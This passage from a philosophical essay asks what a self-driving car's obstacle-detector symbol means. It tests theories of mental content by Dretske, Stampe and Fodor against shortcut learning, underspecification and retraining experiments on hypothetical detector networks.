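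Such a network could use an object's apparent size, since a car that looks small is probably far away. It could also use the point where the object meets the road. On a flat road, if the camera is at height H and has a focal length of f pixels, an object that touches the road y pixels below the horizon is at distance

Z = fH / y.

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and is 1.6 metres above the road, an object that touches the road 56 pixels below the horizon is 20 metres away, and one that touches it 28 pixels below is 40 metres away. The formula works for objects of any size.

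Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of photographs, pasted them into street scenes and varied their size and position separately. The networks' distance estimates followed the position and largely ignored the size. In further tests on one of the networks, erasing the middle of a car had little effect as long as its bottom and side edges remained. They also pasted in objects absent from the training images, such as a refrigerator. The network detected these much better when they had a dark strip of shadow along the base.

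It is sensible for a network to rely on the strip, because most solid objects on a road have a dark edge where they meet the ground. The cue does not depend on what the object is, so it helps the network find objects it has never encountered. But a tree's shadow can also form a dark strip on the road with no object above it.

The experiment shows that a shadow helps a network find an object that is in the picture, but not quite that a shadow alone would make it report an obstacle. The networks estimated distances, whereas the detector in the worked example outputs a yes or a no, and newer networks trained on many more images may use other cues. Still, the experiment provides a plausible mechanism for the third premise. This mechanism is awkward for Fodor's later theory if obstacles set off a detector only through their shadows.

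Machine learning researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but not in unusual places such as a beach.

A shortcut could explain several of the numbers in the table for the worked detector. The 200 shadows that set it off might be those with a sharp, dark edge, while the other 800 were too faint or diffuse. The detector might miss a fifth of the obstacles at dusk because their dark edges no longer stand out from the road. Obstacles, shadows and bags would then be related causes of firing, since each would work through a feature that some members of all three groups share.

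This makes the disjunction look less arbitrary, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the symbol to mean "obstacle". The detector's firing would covary best with the dark edge, and "a dark edge is ahead" is no closer to the ordinary meaning than "an obstacle, a shadow or a bag is ahead". Engineers can try to remove a shortcut by adding pictures of harmless shadows to the training data. If that works, shadows no longer set off that detector, and the argument depends on whatever still does.

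### Images that nobody can tell apart

Training cannot remove every such cause. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov studies Doppelgängers, which are different inputs that an observer cannot tell apart. Following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, he calls two inputs indiscriminable to a subject at a given time if the subject cannot then activate the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. He gives the example of two cat pictures that most people cannot tell apart, though the network MobileNetV2 labels one a tabby and the other a Persian.

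Doppelgängers can form chains. Suppose people notice a change in brightness only if it is at least 2%. A dark patch on the road could then double in brightness in 36 steps, each too small to notice, although anyone could distinguish the first patch from the last. A detector that fires at one end of the chain and not at the other must fire for one patch and not for its neighbour somewhere along the chain, even though the two look the same to people.

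Kamberov proves a general version of this. If chains of Doppelgängers connect all the inputs, every classifier that uses at least two labels gives different labels to some pair that the observer cannot tell apart. If the chains instead leave the inputs in p separate groups, some classifier with m labels avoids this when m is at most p, but none does when m is greater. These limits apply to every possible classifier, so training cannot overcome them.

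Whether two pictures are indiscriminable depends on the observer, so a network can be right to give different labels to a pair that people cannot tell apart. If one picture shows a black crate and the other a shadow, the network may label both correctly by using a difference in the pixels that people cannot see.

The car's controller can also be treated as an observer. Its only input is the detector's yes or no, so it cannot distinguish between any two encounters that make the detector fire, which makes them Doppelgängers of each other for the controller.

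The network receives the pixels and can make finer distinctions, but only between images that differ. From far enough away, a crate and a shadow may produce exactly the same pixels. A network whose output depends only on the current image must then give the same output for both, so it will either raise a false alarm for the shadow or miss the crate. A second sensor or a later image from closer up might distinguish them, but better training could not if the network still received only that first image.

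One cannot defend a causal theory of content by predicting that engineers will eventually build a camera detector that only obstacles can set off. They could remove false alarms by making the detector ignore every ambiguous image, but it would then also miss crates that produce such images, which is the more dangerous error on the road.

### What "obstacle" covers

Whether a firing is a false alarm also depends on what counts as an obstacle. Obstacles such as rocks, people and parked cars are grouped together because hitting one would do harm. They do not form a natural kind, a group such as gold or water whose members share an underlying nature that explains how they behave. Whether hitting an object would do harm depends on the vehicle as well as the object, since a truck can safely drive over a branch that would damage a small car.

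The eCFR text defines automatic emergency braking in terms of an imminent collision with "vehicles, objects, and road users" in or near the car's path, which is a disjunction. The false-activation tests narrow this disjunction. In one test, a steel plate is a solid object in the car's path, but the car must not brake because it can drive over the plate. The dummy cars in the other test would be obstacles if they were in the way, but they stand on either side of the path. The hole under a missing plate would be a good reason to brake, although a hole is hardly an object.

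The standard defines a "lead vehicle" as a vehicle test device, which is a dummy car, and a real car passes the test if it brakes for the dummy. If the car's symbol meant "a car is ahead", it would arguably have passed by making a false report. Reading the symbol as "obstacle" avoids this problem, because a dummy car in the lane is also an obstacle.

Driving datasets differ in which objects they treat as obstacles. The annotation instructions for nuScenes, released in 2019, include a class for debris that is too large to drive over safely, such as a full rubbish bag. An empty bag presumably does not qualify. Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images released in 2016, puts bags in a leftover class with animals, wheelchairs and movable bins, and its benchmark ignores that class when scoring a network. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests the detection of any object on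 the road as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a familiar category. Even an empty bag seems to count under that definition, and perhaps the steel plate does too.

This choice changes the results for the worked detector without changing anything about the detector itself:

| | Bags are not obstacles | Bags are obstacles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obstacles encountered | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Obstacles that set it off | 950 (95%) | 1,070 (89%) |
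| Misses | 50 | 130 |
| False alarms | 320 | 200 |
| Share of firings at obstacles | 75% | 84% |

If bags count as obstacles, 120 firings are no longer false alarms, and 80 cases where the detector stayed silent become misses. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its reported false alarms by rewriting its labelling guide.

Part of the disjunction problem is therefore about where the concept's boundaries lie. Someone who says that "obstacle_ahead" means "obstacle or bag" might have a broader idea of what an obstacle is. But a broader idea cannot explain the 200 firings at shadows. A car can drive through a shadow without harming anything, so no reasonable account of what obstacles have in common would include shadows.

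The detector responds to how things look, not to what would happen in a collision. An empty rubbish bag and one full of bricks can look the same to a camera, but only the second is clearly an obstacle by the nuScenes standard. Annotators sometimes have to guess which kind of bag a picture shows, and a network trained on their labels learns partly from those guesses.

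## Meaning fixed by training and by normal conditions

Even if shadows and bags set off real detectors, they may have no effect on what the symbol means. Perhaps only the causes at work in favourable circumstances fix its content, and anything else that sets it off produces a false report. Stampe suggested in 1977 that these circumstances are normal conditions, while Dretske suggested in 1981 that they are the conditions in which someone learns the symbol.

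### Normal conditions

Stampe gave the example of a tree stump whose twelve rings represent twelve years of growth, because in a normal climate a tree adds one ring a year. In a year of severe drought it may add none, and the stump then misrepresents the tree's age. The drought affects the number of rings but isn't part of what they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to thoughts. A fox in dim light may make someone think of a dog, but the thought is still only about dogs if dim light is not a normal viewing condition. Similarly, "obstacle_ahead" would mean whatever makes the detector fire when the light is good, the lens is clean and the thing ahead is at a suitable distance.

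This approach handles the example detector's misses better than its false alarms. Most of the obstacles it misses appear at dusk, which could easily count as abnormal conditions. But trees cast their darkest and sharpest shadows in bright sun, when the light is good. If shadows set off the detector on clear days at ordinary distances, they are among its causes in normal conditions, and the symbol means at least "obstacle or shadow". The Encyclopedia considers a similar result for people. Someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in good conditions may have only a broader concept of the dog family, rather than a concept of dogs.

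One could define normal conditions more narrowly, for instance as an overcast sky and a distance under 15 metres. But the main reason to choose those limits would be that the detector makes no errors within them, and nobody can count its errors without first deciding what the symbol means. Cummins argues in *Covariance II* that, if thinking is computation, no one can fully describe the ideal conditions without using notions such as knowledge or representation. A carmaker could publish a list of approved conditions, but the symbol's content would then depend on the carmaker's decision.

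Suppose someone nevertheless finds conditions, such as even light and short range, in which only obstacles set off the detector. Fodor pointed out that the conditions might then become part of the content, because firings would correlate equally well with obstacles and with obstacles in even light at short range. He compared a voltmeter with a coin. If a voltmeter reads zero because its terminals are corroded, nobody takes the reading to mean "no voltage, or corroded terminals", because people know what a voltmeter is for. The width of a coin in someone's pocket depends on both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. If either is held constant, the width varies with the other, and there is no reason to say that the width represents one and that the other is a background condition. Without facts about the detector's purpose, there would likewise be no reason to say that its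 firings represent obstacles and that the light and range are background conditions.

Another question is what the symbol means when conditions are not normal. Suppose it means "obstacle" in good light, and at dusk the detector fires at a dark patch on the road. This firing is false only if the symbol still means "obstacle" at dusk. The theory provides only a conditional: if conditions are normal, a firing means that an obstacle is ahead. From this we can work out what the firing would have meant in daylight, but not what it means at dusk. Fodor made the point with insects that bore ring-like marks into a tree. Even if ordinary rings represent years, the insects' rings might represent the damage the insects did. Likewise, the detector's symbol could mean "obstacle" by day and "obstacle or dark patch" at dusk, and then the firing at the dark patch would be true.

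Fodor thought that an appeal to normal conditions works only for things that have a purpose, and that even then it has a drawback. If a symbol's content is whatever causes it in normal conditions, the symbol cannot be false in those conditions. Fodor was prepared to say that false belief is impossible in this sense, and he thought a workable theory would justify accepting that consequence. For a detector, this means that no firing in good light with sound equipment is ever false.

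### The learning period

On Dretske's theory, a symbol gets its content while someone is learning it and can be false only afterwards. In his example, a child learns what a bird is from birds and other things, with feedback from a teacher. Teaching has succeeded once some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief. Information itself cannot be false, but the belief can be, because the structure can occur without the information it developed to carry.

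Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, distinguishes the information responsible for a structure's development from the information the structure developed in order to carry, and reads Dretske as relying on the second idea, which involves a goal. Pictures of obstacles certainly caused changes in the detector's weights, but it is harder to establish from the causal history alone whether the weights changed in order to report obstacles.

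Dretske also had to explain why a child learns one concept from examples that share many properties. Every sample of water, for instance, contains oxygen. He answered that a child taught with these samples has not learned the concept of oxygen, because air and rust also contain oxygen but do not produce the same response. The concept the child has learned depends on which properties of the samples cause the response.

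This test gives an unwelcome result for a network that relies on a shortcut. If every obstacle in the training pictures had a dark lower edge, an engineer can show the network a dark edge with nothing above it. If the network fires, then by Dretske's test it has learned to respond to dark edges.

Fodor called Dretske's proposal "ingenious but hopeless". One of his objections was that learning has no definite end. Children go on making mistakes and being corrected long after they begin to use a word, and their use doesn't become serious at any particular moment. Yet on Dretske's theory, whether a statement is false depends on whether it comes before or after such a moment. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If a period counts as learning only when it produces a perfect indicator, there may never have been a learning period.

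Fodor's main objection applies even if learning is perfect and ends at a definite time. Suppose the detector's training ends at noon, and until then it has fired at every obstacle it was shown and at nothing else. At one o'clock a shadow sets it off. Dretske wants this firing to count as false. But the network has not changed since noon, so the same shadow would also have set it off just before noon. Dretske counts merely possible causes as well as actual ones, as he did in the case of water and XYZ. By noon, then, the detector's firings already depended on whether an obstacle or a shadow was present. Its training therefore gave the symbol the content "obstacle or shadow", which makes the firing at one o'clock true.

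Dretske could reply that if the shadow had appeared before noon, the teacher would have corrected the response. Fodor thought this reply would save the result but abandon the theory, because the content would then depend on the teacher's intention to reward only responses to obstacles, rather than on what the symbol is correlated with. That intention is itself about obstacles, so the theory would be circular. The circularity matters less to an engineer, who may be happy to let designers' intentions settle what a device's output means.

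Another way to avoid the objection is to ignore merely possible causes. According to Artiga (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz, inspired by Dretske's learning period, proposed that a concept can mean only something that actually caused it to originate. If there were no shadows in training, they cannot be part of the symbol's content, however easily they set off the detector later. But there may have been no deer in training either. To include deer and exclude shadows, one would have to say that the symbol originated from obstacles in general, rather than from the particular crates and cars in the pictures or the dark edges beneath them. The training history is compatible with all three descriptions.

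### When a network stops learning

Fodor's objection that learning has no definite end is much weaker for a detector than for a child. Engineers train the network on a finite set of pictures, which they can keep, and then freeze its weights. During training, its outputs do not make any car brake. Some borderline cases remain. For example, engineers may use a separate set of pictures to choose the threshold after freezing the weights, and it is unclear whether those pictures belong to the learning period.

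Updates make the problem worse. Suppose that cars send back pictures of their false alarms, and engineers use them to train the next version. A shadow that sets off version 1 by mistake is then part of version 2's training data. One could treat each version's output as a separate symbol with its own learning period, even though the braking software reads the same variable throughout. But this would not help with a network whose weights change slightly after every journey, because its training never ends. Fodor's objection applies to such a network as much as to a child.

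Fodor's point about the shadow at a minute to twelve also becomes more precise, because there are two ways to introduce a shadow into a network's training. An engineer could show the network the picture without changing any weights, and it would fire, just as it does an hour later. Fodor's objection relies on this experiment. The engineer could instead add the picture and a label to the training set and retrain the network, and the result would then depend largely on the label. The reply about the teacher's correction relies on this second experiment.

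The correction needs no teacher with intentions, because a program compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights. Pictures in the training set have recorded labels, but for any other picture we have to ask which label the annotators would have given it, and that depends on what they understand by "obstacle".

### Shadows in the training set

What the learning-period theory implies for the detector depends on how its makers treated shadows in training:

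| Shadows in the training set | Content of "obstacle_ahead" | A later firing at a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "no obstacle" | "Obstacle", if shadows on the road count as the same kind of thing as those in the set | False |
| Labelled "obstacle" | "Obstacle or shadow" | True |
| Absent | Depends on whether merely possible causes count | Disputed |

The theory works best when shadows in the training set are labeled "no obstacle". These shadows are like the other animals that a child learns not to call birds. Suppose that by the end of training the network ignores every shadow in the set, but later fires at 200 of the 1,000 shadows on the road. Training discouraged responses to the shadows in the set, so it is natural to call those later firings false. But if the 200 are all long evening shadows and the set contained none of those, Fodor could argue that the symbol means "obstacle or long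 evening shadow", because training never discouraged responses to shadows of that kind.

Labels also cannot help the network distinguish a distant crate from a distant shadow that produces the same pixels. If the training set contains such a pair, the network's firings will be imperfectly correlated with obstacles even during the learning period.

If the annotators labeled the shadows "obstacle", the theory clearly implies that the network's firings at shadows are true, because training encouraged them, and that the 800 shadows it ignores on the road are misses. The engineers would not want this result, but it follows whether the annotators were careless or had a strange idea of what an obstacle is.

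The case without shadows resembles an example in *Building Belief* (Stich 1990), which discusses Dretske's later theory. On that theory, an indicator needs to be reliable only in the animal's own surroundings. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and viceroys look like them but don't taste foul. If a bird learns to avoid monarchs where there are no viceroys, its internal state indicates monarchs. If both butterflies are common and the bird cannot tell them apart, the state indicates "monarch or viceroy". By the same reasoning, if a detector learned only from pictures of evenly lit tunnels, its symbol means "obstacle", and a firing at a shadow after the car leaves the tunnel is false.

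Stich then imagines a species of bird that lives all across a state, with many viceroys at one end and none at the other. No principled line separates the birds whose internal state indicates monarchs from those whose internal state indicates either butterfly. A similar problem can arise for a training set, even though anyone can count the shadows in it. Suppose that the engineers filmed in a sunny city but happened to use only footage from cloudy days. It is hard to say whether shadows were a real possibility during training or belonged to a different environment.

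### Networks that agree in training and differ on the road

Every training set leaves out nearly everything that a car might encounter. A detector could answer "yes" or "no" to ten new pictures in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each is logically compatible with a perfect score on the training set. Most of these patterns are absurd and no ordinary network would produce them, but more than one sensible pattern often remains.

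Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes how models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data from a different source. This can happen even when the models differ only in their random seed, a number that typically determines the initial weights and the order of the training pictures. The paper is about medical imaging, and its simulations show that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

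Suppose engineers train two networks, differing only in their random seed, on the same pictures, none of which contains a shadow without an object. Both networks label every training picture correctly. On the road, the first fires at none of the 1,000 shadows, and the second fires at 200 of them, as the worked detector does. If the training data alone fix the content, the two networks' symbols mean the same thing, but the data do not determine what that is, because "obstacle" and "dark edge" both fit every label. If the content also depends on what each network learned to respond to, the first network's symbol can mean "obstacle", but the second network's symbol means "obstacle or shadow", so its firings at shadows are true. Either way, the theory does not show that the second network makes a mistake.

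Engineers can use stress tests to find out how such networks differ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) outlined several kinds, which *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) summarises. One compares a model's results on different parts of the data, as the table for the worked detector does for daylight and dusk. Another uses data from a different source, such as a new city, and a third makes a specific change to the input, such as removing a crate and leaving its shadow. These tests could show that the second network responds to shadows, but the engineers can call that response an error only if they have already decided that the symbol does not mean "obstacle or shadow".

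*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training tends to pick out, of all the conditions that fit the data, the one people have in mind. It analyses a two-layer network that has to learn an "exclusive or" rule, on which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. The data also contain a shortcut, a simpler feature correlated with the right answer. The paper proves that under stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts the weights in many small steps, the shortcut competes with the real rule and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

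The proof shows that training can reliably favour one of several conditions that fit the data, and that it can favour the wrong one. A driving network is far larger than the network in the proof, and finding obstacles is not an "exclusive or" problem. But if a dark edge accompanies every obstacle in the training pictures, the training method may well lead the network to detect the dark edge instead of the obstacle.

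### A consistently mislabelled training set

More data will not help if the labels are consistently wrong. Suppose that a faulty script swaps the labels for obstacles and shadows before training. The network learns to fire at shadows and ignore obstacles. It gets a perfect score because the test labels are swapped too, and the engineers install it in a car that brakes whenever the network outputs the symbol "obstacle_ahead". Most people would say that the symbol is now false almost every time it occurs.

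Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, discusses errors of this kind. A representation reliably misrepresents when most or all of the things it attributes a property to lack that property, and the same error would recur in similar circumstances. Mendelovici compares this to a test that gives people consistent scores but does not measure what it should. The detector with swapped labels fits the definition if its symbol means "obstacle".

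The learning-period theory rules this out. Training fixed the content, and in training the network fired at shadows, so the symbol means "shadow" and its firings are true. Mendelovici argues that all theories that base content on causes or correlations face a similar difficulty, because each specifies conditions in which the correlation determines the content, which makes error impossible in those conditions. A solution to the disjunction problem only has to allow for occasional errors, which these theories can attribute to some other defect, such as poor light or an unfamiliar scene. With the swapped labels there is no other defect, since the training runs smoothly, the hardware works, and the network responds to the same things on the road as it did in training.

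If the annotators label obstacles correctly but also label shadows "obstacle", the detector still fires mostly at obstacles. Mendelovici would count this as closer to an illusion, a regular error in a system that is mostly accurate. Theories based on correlation can often explain illusions as arising in circumstances that played no part in fixing the content. That explanation fails here because the mislabelled shadows were in the training set.

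A defender of the learning-period theory could accept that the symbol means "shadow" and say that the engineers are wrong about their own detector. Mendelovici considers a similar reply about human experience and answers that introspection, behaviour and the brain provide evidence of a representation's content in addition to its correlations. A detector cannot introspect, but the car's behaviour is some evidence that the symbol means "obstacle", since it makes sense to brake for an obstacle but not for a shadow. The variable's name and the purpose for which the engineers built the detector are also evidence. The swapped labels are therefore a strong objection only if a symbol's use or design can give it content, which Dretske's 1981 theory does not allow for a symbol that gets its content from learning.

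Mendelovici also objects that these theories make it too easy to draw conclusions about the world. Suppose an auditor knows that "obstacle_ahead" means "obstacle" and that the network's outputs matched the labels in training. On the learning-period theory, the auditor could infer that the pictures labelled "yes" showed obstacles, without looking at any of them. A defender can reply that the auditor would have had to look at the pictures to find out what the symbol meant. This reply is more convincing for a detector than for a person, who seems to know what an experience of red represents without investigating what has caused such experiences.

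## Fodor's asymmetric dependence applied to a detector

Fodor published his own solution to the disjunction problem in 1987 and revised it in 1990. It determines a symbol's meaning by how the symbol's causes depend on one another, without appealing to training or normal conditions. Shadows set off the detector because they resemble obstacles in the camera image, so if obstacles did not set it off, shadows presumably would not either. The reverse does not hold, because a network that learned to ignore shadows could still respond to obstacles. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a symbol means the cause on which all its other causes asymmetrically depend.

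### The conditions

Uslu (2024), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, quotes three conditions from Fodor's 1990 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the dependence must hold at a single time. Applied to the detector, "obstacle_ahead" means that an obstacle is ahead if:

1. it is a law that obstacles make the detector fire;
2. obstacles have actually made it fire on some occasions;
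3. anything else that makes it fire does so only because obstacles do, while obstacles would still make it fire if the other thing did not;
4. this dependence holds now, whatever the order in which the network learned its responses.

A "law" here can have many exceptions. In *A Theory of Reference*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam compares Fodor's laws to those of geology, which hold only when other things are equal. He takes "cats cause people to say 'cat'" to mean that cats frequently do so. The detector in the worked example can therefore meet the first condition even though it misses 50 obstacles. Fodor also offered the conditions only as sufficient, so a symbol that fails them might get its content in some other way.

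Fodor's fourth condition requires that breaking the basic link would break all the others at the same instant. This rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean "food". If food suddenly stopped making the trained dog salivate, the bell would still do so, at least for a while.

The theory is also supposed to explain what Fodor called the robustness of meaning, which is that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. A glass of milk can make someone think of a cow, and the thought is still about cows. Neither the milk nor the technician's test picture of a crate causes a mistake. *Robustness without asymmetry* (Manfredi and Summerfield, 1992) argues that explaining error and explaining robustness are separate problems that may need separate solutions. A theory that set aside every source of error would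 still have to explain the milk and the test picture. Fodor treats these cases like errors, since both supposedly depend on the link between the symbol and what it means.

For the worked detector, the theory should give the ordinary result that the symbol means "obstacle" and the 320 firings at shadows and bags are false. The frequencies in the table don't affect this, so a sunnier month with more shadows would not change the symbol's meaning, though it could on a theory with a probability threshold. The symbol could mean "obstacle" even if the detector had more false alarms than correct firings.

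### Two ways to break each link

Cummins tests the theory on a person who sometimes mistakes shrews for mice. Mice have a mousey look, and that look makes the person think "mouse". Shrews have the same look, so they produce the same thought. Fodor needs the first of these statements to be true and the second to be false:

1. If mice didn't cause "mouse" thoughts, shrews wouldn't either.
2. If shrews didn't cause "mouse" thoughts, mice wouldn't either.

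The difficulty is that the truth of both statements depends on how an animal stops causing the thought. Either the animal stops looking mousey, or the mousey look stops causing the thought. If shrews stop looking mousey because the person learns to tell them apart from mice, mice still cause the thought, and the second statement is false, as Fodor wants. If the mousey look stops causing the thought, neither animal causes it, and the second statement is true. The first statement is also true in that case, but it is false if mice lose the look, for instance through a disfiguring disease, because shrews would still have it.

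For the detector, the look is whatever pattern in the image the network responds to, such as a dark edge. There are three places to intervene:

| What changes | Do obstacles still set it off? | Do shadows still set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows no longer produce the look | Yes | No |
| The look no longer makes the detector fire | No | No |
| Obstacles no longer produce the look | No | Yes |

If we always break the link between the look and the firing, both statements are true, and the dependence is symmetric. If we always break the link between the object and the look, both are false, and there is no dependence in either direction. We get the asymmetry only if we disconnect the look from the firing for the first statement and stop shadows from producing the look for the second. Cummins concludes that no single interpretation makes the first statement true and the second false. He admits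 he has no decisive answer to a defender who says this only makes the definition a little messy. Still, it is hard to believe that a thought means "mouse" because of two conditionals that have to be interpreted by different rules.

This conclusion seems too strong. Philosophers often evaluate "if A were so, B would be so" by asking whether B is true in the closest possible world where A is true, meaning the one that differs least from the actual world. Suppose the changes in the table get larger from top to bottom. The smallest change that stops shadows from setting off the detector is then in the top row, and obstacles still set it off. The smallest change that stops obstacles from setting it off is in the middle row, and it stops shadows too. The same rule therefore gives both results Fodor needs, provided the changes really do come in this order.

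Cummins doubts that they do. Perhaps shrews look like mice to people, and anyone who learns about shrews becomes unsure about both animals. This doubt is reasonable, but it is about the facts of a particular case and doesn't show that the two statements are inconsistent.

Fodor's own version requires even less. According to a passage quoted in Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, there must be a world in which only cows cause "cow" thoughts, and it must be closer to the actual world than any world in which other things cause them and cows do not. The middle row of the table no longer matters, because nothing sets off the detector after the change in that row. We only have to ask which change is smaller, the one in the top row or the one in the bottom row.

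Fodor did reply to another of Cummins's examples, in which a tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that a girl called Broomhilda, who has never seen one, learns to catch them by practising on shrews. She responds to shrews only because her teachers wanted her to catch mice, but she would respond to mice only because she practised on shrews. Each response depends on the other, so the theory implies that her symbol means "shrew or mouse". Cummins thinks it plainly means "mouse". Fodor answered that the history is irrelevant, because her current dispositions make the link with mice primary.

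Cummins finds it ad hoc to exclude the history of how a symbol was learned. Excluding it is less ad hoc for a network, because two networks with the same weights respond in the same way however they came to have them. But ignoring the history does not create an asymmetry. Suppose that engineers train a detector entirely on computer-generated crates, and it then responds equally well to real ones. Its present responses to real crates need not be more basic than its responses to generated ones. We say that the symbol is about real crates because of the purpose of the training, which Fodor's reply excludes.

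### Retraining a copy of the network

It is hard to know what would happen if shrews stopped looking like mice to someone, but engineers can copy a network, change the copy and count its responses. Suppose networks A, B and C each fire at 950 of 1,000 obstacles and 200 of 1,000 shadows, as the worked detector does. To test whether a network's response to obstacles depends on its response to shadows, the engineers add the 200 shadows to the training set with the label "no obstacle". They train a copy of each network until none of those shadows sets it off, and then count the obstacles that still do.

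Network A still fires at 940 of the 1,000 obstacles. Its response to obstacles does not depend on its response to shadows, so it passes half of Fodor's test.

To test the other half fairly, the engineers should reverse the first test and try to remove network A's response to obstacles while keeping its response to shadows. They take a new copy of the network and label the obstacles "no obstacle" and the 200 shadows "obstacle", much like the faulty script that swapped the labels. If they relabelled only the obstacles, the training set would contain no picture with the label "obstacle", and the copy would learn never to fire at anything. Shadows would stop setting it off, but the same would happen with almost any network, so this would not be a fair test.

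Suppose this also works, and the new copy fires at 190 shadows and no obstacles. Each response can then occur without the other. Any asymmetry depends on the sizes of the two changes, as it does in Fodor's own version of the theory. If the first copy needed 2,000 training steps and the second needed 50,000, the first copy, which responds only to obstacles, is closer to the original, so network A's symbol means "obstacle".

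Network B's early layers blur the image so much that its later layers receive almost the same values for an obstacle as for one of the 200 shadows. The engineers retrain only the later layers. When they remove the response to shadows, the number of obstacles that set off the network falls from 950 to 30. When they remove the response to obstacles, only 5 shadows still set it off. This is the symmetric dependence that Cummins imagined in people who cannot tell shrews from mice even when they know the difference.

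Network C detects obstacles by the strip of shadow where they meet the road, a more extreme form of the reliance on shadows that van Dijk and de Croon found in networks that estimate distance. After it is trained to ignore such strips, only 20 obstacles still set it off. The engineers can remove its response to obstacles without retraining it, by photographing them under lamps on all sides so that no strip forms. The network still fires at 200 ordinary shadows. Obstacles therefore set off network C only because shadows do, and not the other way round.

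| Network | Obstacles that set it off once shadows do not | Shadows that set it off once obstacles do not | What the symbol means on Fodor's theory |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 940 | 190, after much more retraining | "Obstacle" |
| B | 30 | 5 | No single cause is basic |
| C | 20 | 200 | "Shadow" |

If network C's symbol means "shadow", a firing at a tree's shadow is true, and so is a firing at a crate, because there is a shadow under the crate. One could reply that the shadow is only a stage in the causal chain from the crate to the symbol, like the image on the sensor, and that such stages are a difficulty for causal theories in general. But the shadow is a more serious rival to the crate as the symbol's meaning than most such stages are, because it is out on the road and often occurs without a crate.

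### What the retraining tests leave open

Fodor's theory is about what the network in the car depends on now, whereas the retraining test shows what a copy of it can learn. Network A might have begun to use the texture of objects only during retraining. Before that, it might have responded to both obstacles and shadows because of the same feature, a dark edge.

To test the network closer to its present state, the engineers could briefly set one of its internal values to zero, instead of retraining it, and see which responses disappear. If a single value carries the response to the dark edge, the responses to obstacles and shadows would disappear together. Network A would then look symmetric on this test, even though it would look asymmetric on the retraining test. The retraining result also depends on which layers are retrained. If the engineers had also retrained network B's early layers,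 it might have learned to separate obstacles from shadows and behaved like network A.

The size of a change is also hard to measure in a neutral way. Fodor discusses water and its imaginary look-alike, XYZ. He argues that a world where people apply "water" only to XYZ is further away than one where they apply it only to water. In both worlds people must be able to distinguish the two liquids, but in the first they must also give up their disposition to use the word for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Boghossian replies that the change needed to distinguish the liquids need not be equally large in both worlds. A slight alteration to the human nose might make XYZ smell foul, while water remained very hard to identify. In purely physical terms, the XYZ world could then be the closer one. Fodor could count the change in people's intentions as larger, but he cannot rely on intentions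 to measure distance in a theory that is meant to explain meaning.

The same thing could happen to network A. Outdoor shadows often have a bluish tint, and the network might contain an internal value that tracks this tint without affecting the output much. An engineer could then make the network fire only at shadows by changing a couple of weights. Training it to fire only at obstacles would still take 2,000 steps and change millions of weights slightly. By number of weights changed, the shadow-only network would be closer to the original, so the symbol would mean "shadow", even though the original fires at 95% of obstacles and only 20% of shadows. A network has no intention to detect obstacles, so we can't appeal to its intentions to avoid this result.

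Boghossian also argues that the theory needs a possible situation in which only obstacles set off the detector. Without one, we could say that certain combinations of causes always survive together, but not that obstacles are the basic cause. Fodor agreed, but said the situation need not be compatible with the actual laws of nature. This helps the theory when a crate and a shadow produce identical pixels, so no actual camera network can tell them apart. But it weakens the theory's link with experiments, because engineers can test only the changes they can make and cannot measure which of two impossible situations is closer.

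### Obstacles in poor light

Asymmetric dependence could also make the symbol's meaning too narrow. Cummins explains that if some cats never cause "cat" thoughts, a causal theorist has to say why the thought is about all cats and not only those that do cause it, such as the black-and-white ones. Suppose the engineers can easily remove the detector's weaker response to obstacles at dusk without affecting its daylight response, but removing the daylight response always removes the dusk response too. The dusk response then depends asymmetrically on the daylight response. By the reasoning that excludes shadows, the symbol means "obstacle in daylight", and the 160 firings at dusk are false, even though something solid was on the road each time.

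Fodor's third condition offers a way to avoid this problem, because its full wording covers only things that cause the symbol "qua" what they are. An obstacle at dusk sets off the detector because it is an obstacle, and the dusk only makes this less likely, so "obstacle at dusk" is not a separate cause. But a shadow sets off the detector because it has a dark edge, not because it is a shadow, and if the network relies on a shortcut, the same is true of a crate. Read strictly, the condition would then count only the dark edge as a cause.

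### Causes that bypass the camera

The third condition applies to everything that sets off the detector, including causes that have nothing to do with how things look. Adams and Aizawa (1992), in *“X” means X*, argued that Fodor's conditions are both too strong and too weak. In a later paper, they imagined microelectrodes that produce the exact brain activity that makes up someone's symbol "cow". The electrodes would work even if cows had no effect on the person. A blow to the head, a drug or a tumour might do the same. The Encyclopedia points out that if scientists could produce nearly any brain state this way, hardly any symbol would meet the third condition, and the theory would have little use.

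Uslu replies on Fodor's behalf that such causes are only secondary. A drug can make people think of a cow only if they already know what it is like to see one, so the drug's effect depends on the link between cows and the thought. This might be right about people, but the dependence is on their past, and Fodor requires one that holds now. It is wrong about a car, because a technician can set "obstacle_ahead" to 1 with a diagnostic tool even if nobody has ever trained the car's network.

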